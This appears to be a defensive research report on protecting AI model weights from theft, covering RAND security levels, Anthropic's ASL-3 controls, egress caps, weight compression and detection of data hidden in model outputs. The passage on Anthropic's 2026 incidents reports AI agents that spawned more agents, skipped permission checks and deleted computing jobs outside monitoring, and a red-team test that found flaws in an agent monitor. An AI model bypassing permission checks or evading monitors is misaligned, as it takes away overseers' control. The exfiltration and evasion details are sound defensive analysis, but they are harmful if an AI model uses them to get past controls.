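The cloud provider can supply the building and the separate machines, and the lab can hire the red team. The lab's own employees have to do most of the rest, because only they know who needs the weights and what normal use looks like.

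The restricted interface is the most unusual measure in the list. At SL3, even a trusted researcher can't open the weights as a file. RAND offers three ways to let people work without doing so:

- Researchers can call only functions that the security team has approved. For example, one function might accept text and return the model's answer.
- Researchers can run any code they like on a secure server, but the server releases only a trickle of data, such as less than 1% of the size of the weights in a year.
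- Researchers can use the weights freely on an isolated computer, in a room where nobody can bring in or take out a storage device.

Approving functions takes expertise, because a function that looks harmless can leak the weights. For example, a thief could repeatedly call a function that returns one weight until they had them all. The isolated room is easier to understand, but it is expensive and hard to scale up. RAND notes that many popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings need full access to the weights, so they fail all three tests. Researchers who use those tools will be slowed down the most.

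SL3 also limits how many people can use the more flexible interfaces. Up to 100 people may run code behind an output limit, 50 may use the isolated network, and 20 may copy the weights. These caps were probably written for bigger companies. In a lab of 300, the 100-person cap would still allow a third of the staff to have access. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. A small lab should find the cut easier than a large one, since fewer people would lose access.

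Staffing is harder for a small lab than for a large one, because the minimum of 24 security staff is more than 5% of any lab with fewer than 480 people. At a 300-person lab, 5% would be 15 people, so the minimum applies and security staff make up 8% of the company. That is about three times as many as the one-in-40 ratio suggests, and would cost $4.8 million a year at $200,000 each. At least one must have hands-on experience of state-level hacking groups, and people with that experience have many other job offers.

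Some of the insider programme is cheap. RAND cites a US defence department study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of cases, colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. A lab can act on such warnings only if staff know whom to tell. The decoys are more doubtful, since many of RAND's experts thought they don't work.

### SL4 and SL5

SL4 moves the most important protections from software to hardware. Hardware limits how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights, and special processors keep the weights encrypted while the model runs. RAND suspects that a standard cloud service can't support this. The SL4 security team of about 100 people would be a third of a 300-person lab. At SL5, most work on the weights happens on a network with no outside connection, and RAND says nobody can currently reach that level. RAND thought labs could carry out most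 of its urgent recommendations, such as centralising the weights and starting an insider programme, within about a year if they prioritised them, but that protection against the most capable states might take five years. It gives no separate estimate for reaching SL4, which would presumably take a length of time between the two.

### Where labs stand now

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few very advanced labs might have begun some of SL4, and that others were much further behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that nobody had published the labs' actual levels. A summary of *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* also places most labs at SL2 or SL3.

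Newer assessments are slightly more favourable. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. RAND's 2026 follow-up on research ideas says only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels.

None of these is an audit, and there are reasons to doubt the higher estimates. The same 2026 commentary describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began. Gaining access to a model is very different from copying its weights, but SL3 requires suppliers with sensitive access to be as secure as the lab, and many labs probably fall short on contractor security.

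The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, with Mistral last. These grades cover a company's whole approach to safety, including its governance and research, so Mistral's grade is weak evidence of how well it guards its unreleased weights.

The leading labs have probably met most of the requirements for SL2 and many of those for SL3, but nobody outside them can confirm that any lab meets all of SL3. Smaller labs are likely to be lower, since the estimates mostly describe companies that can afford a large security team. Their lower level matters if SL3 is the right target for smaller labs. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post reviewing the companies' safety claims, argues that SL3 was appropriate for the models of the time, because criminals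 who stole the weights might publish them.

### What laws and codes require

Most of the pressure to reach a level still comes from voluntary commitments. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, while a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some of these practices into law. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also compared the policies of 12 companies, including smaller developers such as Cohere and Magic. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the security of weights among the elements these policies share.

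The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes close to requiring SL3 without using the name. Its security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the EU's AI Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers who sign must set a security goal that covers at least insiders and non-state outside attackers, which is roughly OC3. They also promise a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the Code defines as going "beyond best practice" (METR, 2025). Signing is optional, but the Act requires adequate cybersecurity for these models either way.

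The Code makes some allowances for smaller developers. A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, which helps a lab that can't copy a large company's set-up. The Code also allows simpler compliance for small and medium firms and for "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 staff and limited revenue or assets, so a 300-person lab might qualify. These allowances mainly reduce paperwork, and the security goal stays the same. A bigger exception is that the security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anybody can download. A small lab some way behind the frontier may therefore have no obligations under this part of the Code.

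California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to some small labs but requires little of them on security and doesn't name a RAND level. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. A lab of 300 people with a very successful product could exceed that revenue. Smaller developers above the computing threshold must still publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents, which include a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury.

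### Do the levels measure security?

Critics often complain that level schemes confuse a written policy with actual security. Suppose a lab requires two people to approve every change to sensitive code but keeps an emergency override that engineers routinely use. The lab can claim to have two-party authorisation even though an attacker with one engineer's login can still change the code.

RAND anticipated this complaint. It describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and warns that a rigid list can distract a security team from its own organisation's needs. The lab in the example above would fail SL3 because RAND specifically rules out that kind of override. The outside red team has to attack each of the two independent layers separately, and if either one fails, the whole system fails. The complaint therefore applies more to a lab that declares itself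 "SL3" after completing a checklist than to RAND's scheme. But customers and governments often see only the declaration, so they should ask what the red team found.

More fundamentally, the whole scale rests on expert judgement. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND describes the scores as a rough centre of opinion, not a calculated average. In summarising the table, RAND counts eight vectors as feasible only for states in one chapter and about a dozen in another passage. Nobody has shown that labs with SL3 measures lose their weights less often than labs without them, and such a study would be nearly impossible while confirmed thefts are so rare.

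RAND accepts most of this and thinks its scores may well understate the threat, since states use methods that the public hasn't discovered. As with the attacker classes, the experts agreed most about the lowest levels. They differed over details of SL3. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A small lab is mostly concerned with the first three levels, where the advice is most dependable. Even there, the experts disagreed about which measures matter most, which makes it harder for a lab that can afford only half of them to choose. They agreed overwhelmingly that modern, well-run basic infrastructure comes first.

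The benchmarks' age is a bigger worry than either complaint, because AI has made attackers more capable since RAND drew up its lists of measures in 2024. RAND gave amateurs a score of 1 for finding and using a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, and gave lone professionals a 2. By May 2025, as Thiergart noted, somebody had used OpenAI's o3 model to find such a flaw in the Linux kernel. A lab that completes the SL2 list today may therefore stop fewer OC2 attackers than RAND expected. RAND said the benchmarks would need correcting over time, and labs can make some corrections themselves. A sensible first step for a lab at SL2 would be to install critical fixes on its production systems within SL3's seven days instead of waiting up to 21.

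## Anthropic's path from two part-time security staff to its ASL-3 standard

RAND's levels describe what a well-defended lab has in place, but not how a lab with hardly any security staff gets there. Anthropic is the best-documented example. It has published its security standards, its changes to them and some of its failures. Nearly all of this is Anthropic's own account, and outsiders have publicly checked little of it.

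### A team of two

Jeffrey Ladish said in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that he and Ben Mann were Anthropic's whole security team in 2022, and that both worked on security part-time. By February 2024, when he said this, Ladish had left the company and the team had grown to a few dozen people under Jason Clinton, who had come from Google. Ladish said the team was due to double soon.

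Anthropic has published the share of its staff who work on security without giving its total headcount. Ladish's figures allow a rough estimate.

| Date | People working on security | Share of staff | Estimated headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Two, both part-time | Unknown | Unknown |
| Early 2024 | "A few dozen", taken as 24 to 48 | About 8% | 300 to 600 |
| May 2025 | 48 to 96, if the team doubled as planned | 5.2% | 900 to 1,850 |

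The last column shows the company's estimated total staff, which is the number of security staff divided by their share of the company. For May 2025, 48 ÷ 0.052 is about 920. These totals may be too low, because Anthropic's percentages include "security-adjacent" jobs that Ladish may not have counted. If both percentages cover the same jobs, the rest of the company grew faster than its security team.

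Ladish's count leaves out Nova DasSarma, Anthropic's lead systems architect, who looked after both security and the company's computing clusters. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, interviewed her for its podcast in March 2022. She mostly gave general advice, so the interview is better evidence of how Anthropic's engineers thought about security than of what they had installed.

DasSarma wanted labs to limit who can read the weights directly and to watch for unusual behaviour. If every employee works in San Francisco and somebody tries to open files from Omaha, software should raise an alert. This is inexpensive for a small company whose staff have predictable habits, although an attacker who controls a laptop in San Francisco won't trigger the alert.

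She also suggested archiving old checkpoints, the intermediate copies of a model that a lab saves during training and often leaves online long after anyone needs them. A lab can encrypt them and move them to a cloud archive such as Amazon Glacier, where retrieval takes several hours. Any request for a file sets off an alarm, and the security team can use the delay to find out who made the request. The current model can't go into the archive because customers are using it.

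DasSarma thought that social attacks worked more often than any others. For example, an attacker might befriend an employee at a party, even someone in operations who has never worked with the weights, then get invited into the office and plug in a USB device. DasSarma's remedies were background checks, a small organisation and staff who share its aims.

Each extra defence slows research down. DasSarma described the secure rooms in which the US military develops software, where nobody can bring in a device or take out code. Developers inside need their own copies of all the documentation and code packages they would normally download, any of which could contain a flaw. A lab also can't serve customers over the internet from such a room. Her compromise was to keep most of the system isolated and route all outside contact through one small gatekeeper program, ideally one that engineers have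 proved correct.

She broadly agreed with her interviewer that nobody could reliably keep out a well-funded state. She put much of her effort into detection, because a lab that notices an attack in progress can contain it for longer. Some defences also depend on an organisation's size. The only protection she saw against one sophisticated attack on phones was to give phones almost no access or do without them. She thought a larger organisation would struggle to enforce that without a very strong security culture. By that reasoning, a lab of 50 committed people could follow rules that a company of 1,000 would ignore, but the lab would have few people to respond to alarms.

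### From ASL-2 to ASL-3

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy bases a model's protections on what the model can do. RAND defines its security levels by the type of attacker, whereas Anthropic defines its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by the harm that a model could help people cause.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reprints the company's baseline standard, ASL-2, which requires security that can "likely thwart most opportunistic attackers", much like RAND's SL2. Anthropic must review its suppliers, train its staff, log visitors, encrypt disks, and keep the weights on a limited set of approved systems. It also needs outside validation, such as a SOC 2 report. A well-run software firm already does much of this, apart from restricting where weights are kept.

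ASL-3 applies to models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The deployment part of the standard covers customers who try to get such help through the normal product. To guard against theft, the ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights."

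The 2023 policy listed specific measures for ASL-3, such as letting staff use the weights only through managed interfaces. The October 2024 version replaced the list with broader criteria. Anthropic has to map the likely attacks, follow established security frameworks, plan audits, and document how it meets the standard on other companies' machines. It expects to need 5–10% of its employees in security and related work.

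Looser criteria let a security team drop a measure that proves useless, and Anthropic later called its old lists "overly rigid". But looser criteria also make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company has complied. Anthropic partly made up for this with a non-binding plan, which is in its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The plan included research tools that work without direct access to the weights, fake weights as bait for intruders, and sweeps of the offices for hidden listening devices.

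### What Anthropic activated in May 2025

Anthropic activated ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4. It hadn't established that the model needed the standard, but it couldn't rule that out. Anthropic said the security part of the standard included more than 100 controls, and it described a few of them. An attack by a criminal group shows what the main ones do.

If the group sends an engineer a malicious program disguised as a useful tool, allowlisting on Anthropic's laptops stops it from starting. The attackers can then try to misuse something the laptop already allows. A poisoned Python package, for example, is largely text that the approved Python program reads and carries out, and a simple allowlist checks only that program. Anthropic claims only that allowlisting and its detection software together block "less sophisticated malware".

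If the attackers get in this way, they may steal the engineer's login to the code repository and try to alter the software that handles the weights. Anthropic's change management rules make this harder by requiring a cryptographic signature for every change to its most sensitive repositories, which the attackers can't produce with a stolen password. Some changes need extra reviews, and a designated team owns each critical part of the code. The attackers' best hope is to make a harmful change look routine, because Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

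Attackers could also request the weights directly. Under Anthropic's two-party authorisation, an employee requesting access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The access then expires automatically. Attackers with only one person's password would have neither the key nor a colleague to approve the request. If they controlled an engineer's laptop, they could wait until the engineer got permission and then use the open session. They would have to act before the access expired, and Anthropic's preliminary limits on outbound data would slow the copying.

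These rules work only if staff can't get round them. In May 2025, Anthropic listed the improvements it still planned, and the first was to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Such gaps are normal in a new security programme, but only Anthropic knows how large they were when the standard came into force.

Outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements. Anthropic did not name the auditors or describe the flaws they found. It also holds several certificates for its general security management, including SOC 2 Type 2 and the international standard ISO 27001.

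### Attackers the standard leaves out

| ASL-3 covers | ASL-3 excludes |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and terrorist groups | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and their own new attack methods |
| Corporate espionage teams | State programmes that target Anthropic specifically |
| State hacking that uses broad, untargeted methods | Insiders who work for a state, willingly or not |
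| Employees with no access to systems that process weights | Employees who have such access or can request it |

Anthropic calls the employees in the last row "sophisticated insiders", a term it defines only by their access. It therefore covers a junior researcher who can request an hour with the weights, but not an expert hacker in the sales department who can't. Two-party authorisation makes theft harder for that researcher, but Anthropic doesn't promise to prevent it. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so a lab can meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3.

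Anthropic justifies excluding these groups by arguing that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This argument is reasonable for a state that already has a weapons programme, but weaker for one that wants the weights to catch up commercially or to run its own hacking operations. A disgruntled researcher might also give the weights to someone who does need the model's help to do harm.

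Until 14 May 2025, the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened the exclusion that day and activated ASL-3 later that month. The timing suggests that the company might not have met the earlier requirement, but it could also have noticed, while preparing to comply, that it had promised more than it intended.

### Could a cloud provider's staff take the weights?

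Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so its weights are in all three companies' data centres. Habryka (2025) argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that this probably put Anthropic in breach of its own policy.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, noted that ASL-3 covers corporate espionage teams and saw nothing in the policy's text that exempts teams at the cloud providers. He argued that if a senior executive ordered a theft, such a team could reach the machines and alter the access logs. A competent team with unlimited physical access could then extract the weights from a machine that was running the model. As evidence that ordinary data centres can't prevent this, he cited Anthropic's paper on confidential computing, which protects data even while a machine is using it. Most of the protections in the paper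 were not standard practice.

Habryka objected that the policy promised more security than Anthropic could deliver. He didn't think a theft was likely, and gave a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk in the next year. He also didn't regard Anthropic's choice as especially reckless.

Two people at Anthropic answered him. Jason Clinton, by then the deputy chief information security officer, wrote that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He declined to discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, who later led a rewrite of the policy, said that the May 2025 change had put this scenario out of scope, because people with authorised access at a partner company also count as insiders. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from their partners.

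Habryka objected that nobody would normally call an executive at Google an Anthropic insider. Karnofsky replied that he had used "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and that he couldn't say why the policy instead refers to access to "systems that process" them. He accepted that the standard does cover a partner's employees who have physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. He believed Anthropic was highly protected against them, but said he didn't know all the details.

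Another participant in the discussion pointed out that Amazon's Nitro servers give the company's employees no way to log in to a customer's machine, and that the security firm NCC Group had examined the design and found no gaps. Habryka replied that people with physical access to the hardware have often defeated such protections. NCC Group's review is the closest thing to an outside check in the dispute, but it covers only one of the three providers.

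Habryka was right that the wording is unclear. His case that Anthropic actually breached its standard is weaker, because it depends on what a skilled team could do to particular servers, and neither side published a test. Karnofsky had said he would press for clearer wording, but three months later, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report defined sophisticated insiders in the same way and didn't mention cloud staff. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company also considered studying whether it could use confidential computing throughout model development, but chose two other projects.

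A small lab has the same exposure and less bargaining power. Its weights can't be safer than the company that hosts them.

### Commitments and incidents in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company still promises to maintain ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. It now treats RAND's SL4, a security level meant to defend against state attackers, only as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also dropped its implied promise to pause development if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, arguing that a careful lab that slows down alone will fall behind less careful ones.

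Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, preferred this honesty to commitments that Anthropic wouldn't have kept. They also noted that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. An outside party reviews each year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but this review doesn't test whether anyone could steal the weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the same structure of industry recommendations, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports.

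The roadmap's goals are public but not binding. As of October 2026, Anthropic aimed to complete most of a list of security improvements by July 2027. It had added goals for guarding data centres because it was now building its own. It had also built a prototype of an isolated research environment, without the physical security a real one would need. Anthropic says in the roadmap that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

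In April 2026, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its newest model, Mythos, was a more attractive target than earlier ones, and staff were running large numbers of AI agents that the existing monitoring couldn't track. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

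Part of the work was to cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Anthropic's October 2024 plan had already called for removing persistent, high-privilege access to the weights, but the company evidently still had too much standing access of some kind eleven months after ASL-3 came into force.

Anthropic also had a breach through a supplier in April, probably the Mythos Preview incident that *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes. Contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and got a key to several models. They could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip. The company then contained it within 90 minutes,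 and nobody took any weights. The response was fast, but two weeks is a long time for a company with central monitoring to miss a breach like this.

A second failure happened inside the company. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and old instructions led it to start more agents that skipped permission checks. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts that one of those agents deleted many computing jobs, which is how Anthropic discovered the agents. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the agents. New controls would very likely block the same mistake, but the monitoring still doesn't cover all staff on sensitive clusters.

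Anthropic let a METR employee test part of this monitoring by spending three weeks attacking the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The employee found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The test is better evidence than a certificate, but the findings are not very reassuring. It also concerned the behaviour of agents, so it only indirectly tested the protections against weight theft.

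The August risk report keeps states and sophisticated insiders out of scope and adds that no frontier developer can currently stop them. According to rud.is, it also predicts that defence will get harder because new computing sites vary in how secure they are, AI is improving attackers' skills faster than defenders can respond, and measures against distillation make outright theft more attractive by comparison. The report lists ten controls for protecting the weights and attaches caveats to six, but the public version redacts the caveats and doesn't identify the six controls.

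### What a lab a third of the size could copy

Anthropic had roughly 900 to 1,850 staff when it activated ASL-3, at or above the top of the small-lab range. A lab about a third that size, with 400 staff, would have a security team of 21 if it matched Anthropic's 5.2% share of staff in security. That is three fewer than RAND's minimum for SL3 but within the range expected under Anthropic's own standard.

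A team of that size could run many of the same controls because it wouldn't have to invent them. The table shows seven controls from Anthropic's February 2026 list. The last column is a judgement about a lab that rents its computing.

| Control | Effect on an attacker | Where a smaller lab would get it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware security keys | A fake login page captures nothing useful | Bought |
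| Device authorisation | A login fails on the attacker's own computer | Bought, with set-up by staff |
| Rules on where requests come from | The cloud rejects stolen credentials from outside approved networks | Cloud provider |
| Hourly login for powerful accounts | A stolen session soon stops working | Cloud provider |
| Limits on storage locations | Nobody can copy weights to an outside storage account | Cloud provider |
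| Separate networks | Access to one system doesn't open the next | Cloud provider, with design by staff |
| Central monitoring | Unusual activity raises an alarm | Bought, with staff or contractors to respond |

Anthropic has never said how much of its security comes from its cloud providers, but it must be a large part. The providers guard most of the buildings and supply the tools for several of the controls above. Anthropic also requires partners that host its models to have equivalent protections, including audit logs and safeguards against their own insiders. A smaller customer gets much the same standard product, but it probably can't negotiate special terms or inspect the provider's work as closely as Anthropic can.

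Two-party authorisation for the weights takes some engineering, but it should be easier at a smaller lab, where the person approving a request is likely to know the person making it. Allowlisting takes constant work at a lab of any size. DasSarma's archive for old checkpoints needs very little staff time, and a lab of 50 people could set one up.

Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Anthropic took 20 months to go from its first policy to an ASL-3 standard that still had exceptions, with a few dozen security staff for much of that period. A lab that starts this work only once its model is dangerous will finish too late. Anthropic also had unusual motives and plenty of investors' money, so another lab with the same headcount might well take longer.

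A lab of 400 people could therefore plausibly reach something like Anthropic's May 2025 security within two years, again excluding attacks by states and trusted insiders. Keeping up afterwards would be harder, because the 150 engineers Anthropic reassigned in April 2026 would be more than a third of that lab's staff.

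## Limiting outbound data so that weights are slow to steal

Most of the controls a small lab could copy from Anthropic would protect any valuable file. An egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave the network, protects weights because they are so large. The weights of a 500-billion-parameter model fill about a terabyte, so a cap can make copying them out take weeks, while a stolen password could still be sent out almost instantly.

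The time depends on three numbers:

time to copy = size of the weights ÷ (compression factor × permitted rate)

The compression factor is how many times smaller the thief can make the file before sending it. Network engineers measure rates in bits per second, and a terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Without compression, a cap of 100 megabits per second gives:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 100,000,000 bits per second = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

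| Permitted rate | 1 terabyte, uncompressed | Shrunk sixteenfold first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 83 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 14 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 5.8 days |
| 0.1 megabits per second | 2.5 years | 58 days |

With no cap, a data-centre connection of 10 gigabits per second would carry the uncompressed file in about 13 minutes. The same caps do little to protect research code, because a gigabyte of code can be copied out in just over two hours at 1 megabit per second.

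### Why somebody has to be watching

A thief whom nobody notices can simply wait. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, express this with a simple formula. If the defender has the same chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, and the copying takes *T* days, the thief's chance of finishing is:

(1 − *p*)^*T*

If the lab has a 5% chance of noticing the theft each day, a thief who needs 93 days has less than a 1% chance of finishing, but one who needs 5.8 days has a 74% chance. At a daily chance of only 0.1%, the value Brown and colleagues use, even the 93-day theft succeeds 91% of the time, so the cap achieves very little.

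The formula holds the daily chance of detection constant, but the researchers acknowledge that a thief who sends more data is probably easier to spot, which helps the defender. They also assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it, so cutting the connection when the thief has 80% of the file would still prevent most of the harm.

Someone must also be able to cut the connection at any hour. A thief who starts copying at 6 p.m. on a Friday under a cap of 100 megabits per second will finish at about 4 p.m. on Saturday. A small lab that watches its network only during office hours therefore needs a much lower cap, or an outside company with permission to shut down the connection.

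### Anthropic's preliminary limits

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, it described most of its new controls as established good practice but called its limits on outbound data "a more unique, experimental control". Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft.

Anthropic has not published the permitted rate or any test of the limits. It reports that setting the limits required its engineers to work out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic expected a larger benefit later, once the limits were low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected, even after breaking into much of the company. It also saw the limits as preparation for moving the weights to networks with no outside connection, if that became necessary.

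Anthropic's later claims about its limits on outbound data are no stronger. Its February 2026 risk report describes the weights as "multi-terabyte" and the limits as making a large theft slower and easier to detect. The limits were still on the company's list of controls in August, according to rud.is, but outsiders can't tell whether one of the redacted caveats applies to them.

A small lab could get the mundane benefit fairly quickly, because it has fewer systems to map. But it also has legitimate reasons to move a terabyte. Each time it releases a model, it has to copy the weights to the machines that serve customers, sometimes at another cloud company. If engineers lift the cap on outbound data for every transfer, a thief can wait for the next one and copy the weights out then. It is safer to send weights through a separate route that allows only approved destinations and takes two people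 to open.

### How much smaller a thief can make the file

Developers usually stop at fourfold compression because the compressed model has to answer customers quickly. A thief doesn't have that constraint. Brown and colleagues tested how far weights would shrink if the thief accepted a damaged copy and repaired it later with further training.

The two models tested are small open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The scores below are from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25%. The original models use 16 bits per parameter, so the compression factor is 16 divided by the number of bits per parameter after compression.

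| Model | Bits left per parameter | Compression factor | Score after repair | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5% | 70.5% |

Results for the smaller model support the paper's claim of sixteenfold compression "with minimal trade-offs", although the actual figure is closer to fourteenfold. Repairing the compressed 

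copy took 1 billion tokens of training, about 0.01% of what Alibaba had used to train the original model. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same repair training, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed copy.

The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at elevenfold compression. It received only 50 million tokens of repair training, one-twentieth as much as the smaller model, which may explain much of the loss. A thief who can afford to run a frontier model can probably afford more repair training than that.

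The paper also mentions compression of 100-fold or more, but the evidence is weak. It comes from measuring how closely the compressed weights of Llama-3-70B, a larger model from Meta, matched the originals. The team did not repair that model or test its answers. But larger models seemed easier to compress, so a lab shouldn't assume that its own model would be harder to compress than the small ones.

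For planning, a lab can reasonably assume that a thief could compress 16-bit weights sixteenfold, to about 1 bit per parameter. If the lab already stores its weights at one byte per parameter, the factor is only about eight, because the compressed copy ends up the same size. For 500 billion parameters, that copy would be roughly 63 gigabytes.

Brown and colleagues also tried three ways to make theft harder or less rewarding. One method, training a model to resist compression, made the compressed copy only 3–10% larger. Another was to constantly rearrange the weights so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. This looked more promising until the team found a way to undo it for a single layer, though recovering a whole model this way was much harder.

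The third was a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records which data centre a copy came from and when. It took a tenth of a second to compute for one layer, and the team could still read it perfectly after further training. They did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. A watermark can't stop a theft, but if a stolen model turns up, the lab could use the mark to identify which of its suppliers to investigate.

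### Customers' answers are outbound data too

A lab can set a very low cap on outbound data from a research cluster. For example, RAND's SL3 limit of 1% of the weights' size per year works out to about 2,500 bits per second for a terabyte of weights. The machines that serve customers can't work under such a cap because every answer has to leave the network.

Brown and colleagues estimate that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. For a small lab with 1 million daily users, an assumed figure, that comes to:

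240,000 bits × 1,000,000 users = 240 billion bits, or 30 gigabytes a day

This averages 2.8 megabits per second. Traffic is uneven, so the lab might need a cap of about 10 megabits per second to handle busy hours. A thief who could use all of that capacity would need only 14 hours to send a terabyte shrunk to a sixteenth of its size.

The lab can slow theft much more by controlling what data leaves as well as how much. Suppose all traffic passes through one gateway, which releases only normal-looking text answers to customers who asked for them. An attacker who controls the serving machines then has to hide the weights inside answers to accounts the attacker also controls. Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker holds at most 0.2% of accounts and that hidden data makes up at most a tenth of each answer. On those assumptions, stealing this small lab's weights would take about 28 years.

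That figure is too optimistic, because the estimate of ten pages a day is for people chatting with a model. A customer whose AI agents write code all day could easily receive a hundred times as much. If the attacker's accounts received that much, the time would fall from 28 years to about three and a half months. The lab should therefore limit each account's output as well as the total.

Weights can be stolen much faster from a service that sends images and audio as well as text. In the paper's main scenario, a thief tries to steal a 1.8-trillion-parameter model from a service with 100 million daily users. The paper's assumptions imply that this would take about 16 years if the service sent only text, but 118 days if each user also received one image a day. If the weights were compressed 32-fold, it would take about six months with text alone and four days with images. Brown and colleagues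 suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from the systems that produce images and audio. A small lab could do this without much trouble, and the machines that hold its most valuable weights would then need to send out only text.

### Checking answers for hidden data

A gateway can block an answer made of long strings of numbers, but it can't easily detect a message hidden in the word choice of a normal answer. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose checking answers against a trusted copy of the model. One member of the team works at Anthropic.

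A lab can limit how much data an attacker hides in a language model's answers by running the same questions again on a trusted copy and comparing the results. For each token, the model calculates how likely every possible next token is, then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the lab records the seed, the second run should produce almost exactly the same answer. Small rounding differences between machines leave about 2% of tokens with more than one plausible choice. An attacker can hide data in those choices, but hiding it anywhere else risks producing tokens that the trusted copy would not have chosen.

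The serving system logs each question, answer and seed. A separate verification server picks a random sample and checks every token in it, and security staff look into any pattern of mismatches. Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the server can process a finished text in one pass instead of one token at a time.

The tests covered four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 real prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. With the checks in place on the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker who avoided detection could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity, which would slow a theft at least 200-fold. For example, stealing a 1-terabyte model from a very busy service would take more than 200 days instead of one.

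Rinberg and colleagues assume the weights can't be compressed. Sixteenfold compression would cut their 200 days to less than two weeks. The small lab above is in a better position because it sends out much less data. Even if an attacker received every answer the lab produced, stealing the weights would take about 14 months.

The 0.5% limit is a theoretical maximum for the prompts the team tested, and a real attacker would probably manage less. But an attacker can also choose prompts that the model could continue in many equally good ways, and the researchers say nobody has yet measured how much this would help the attacker.

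The scheme also assumes that the attacker can't control the verification server, the logs or the choice of answers to check, and has no other way to send data out. If the same stolen administrator account controls both the serving machines and the verification server, the attacker can switch off the checks. The verification server doesn't have to respond to customers quickly, so a lab could keep it almost entirely disconnected from the rest of its network.

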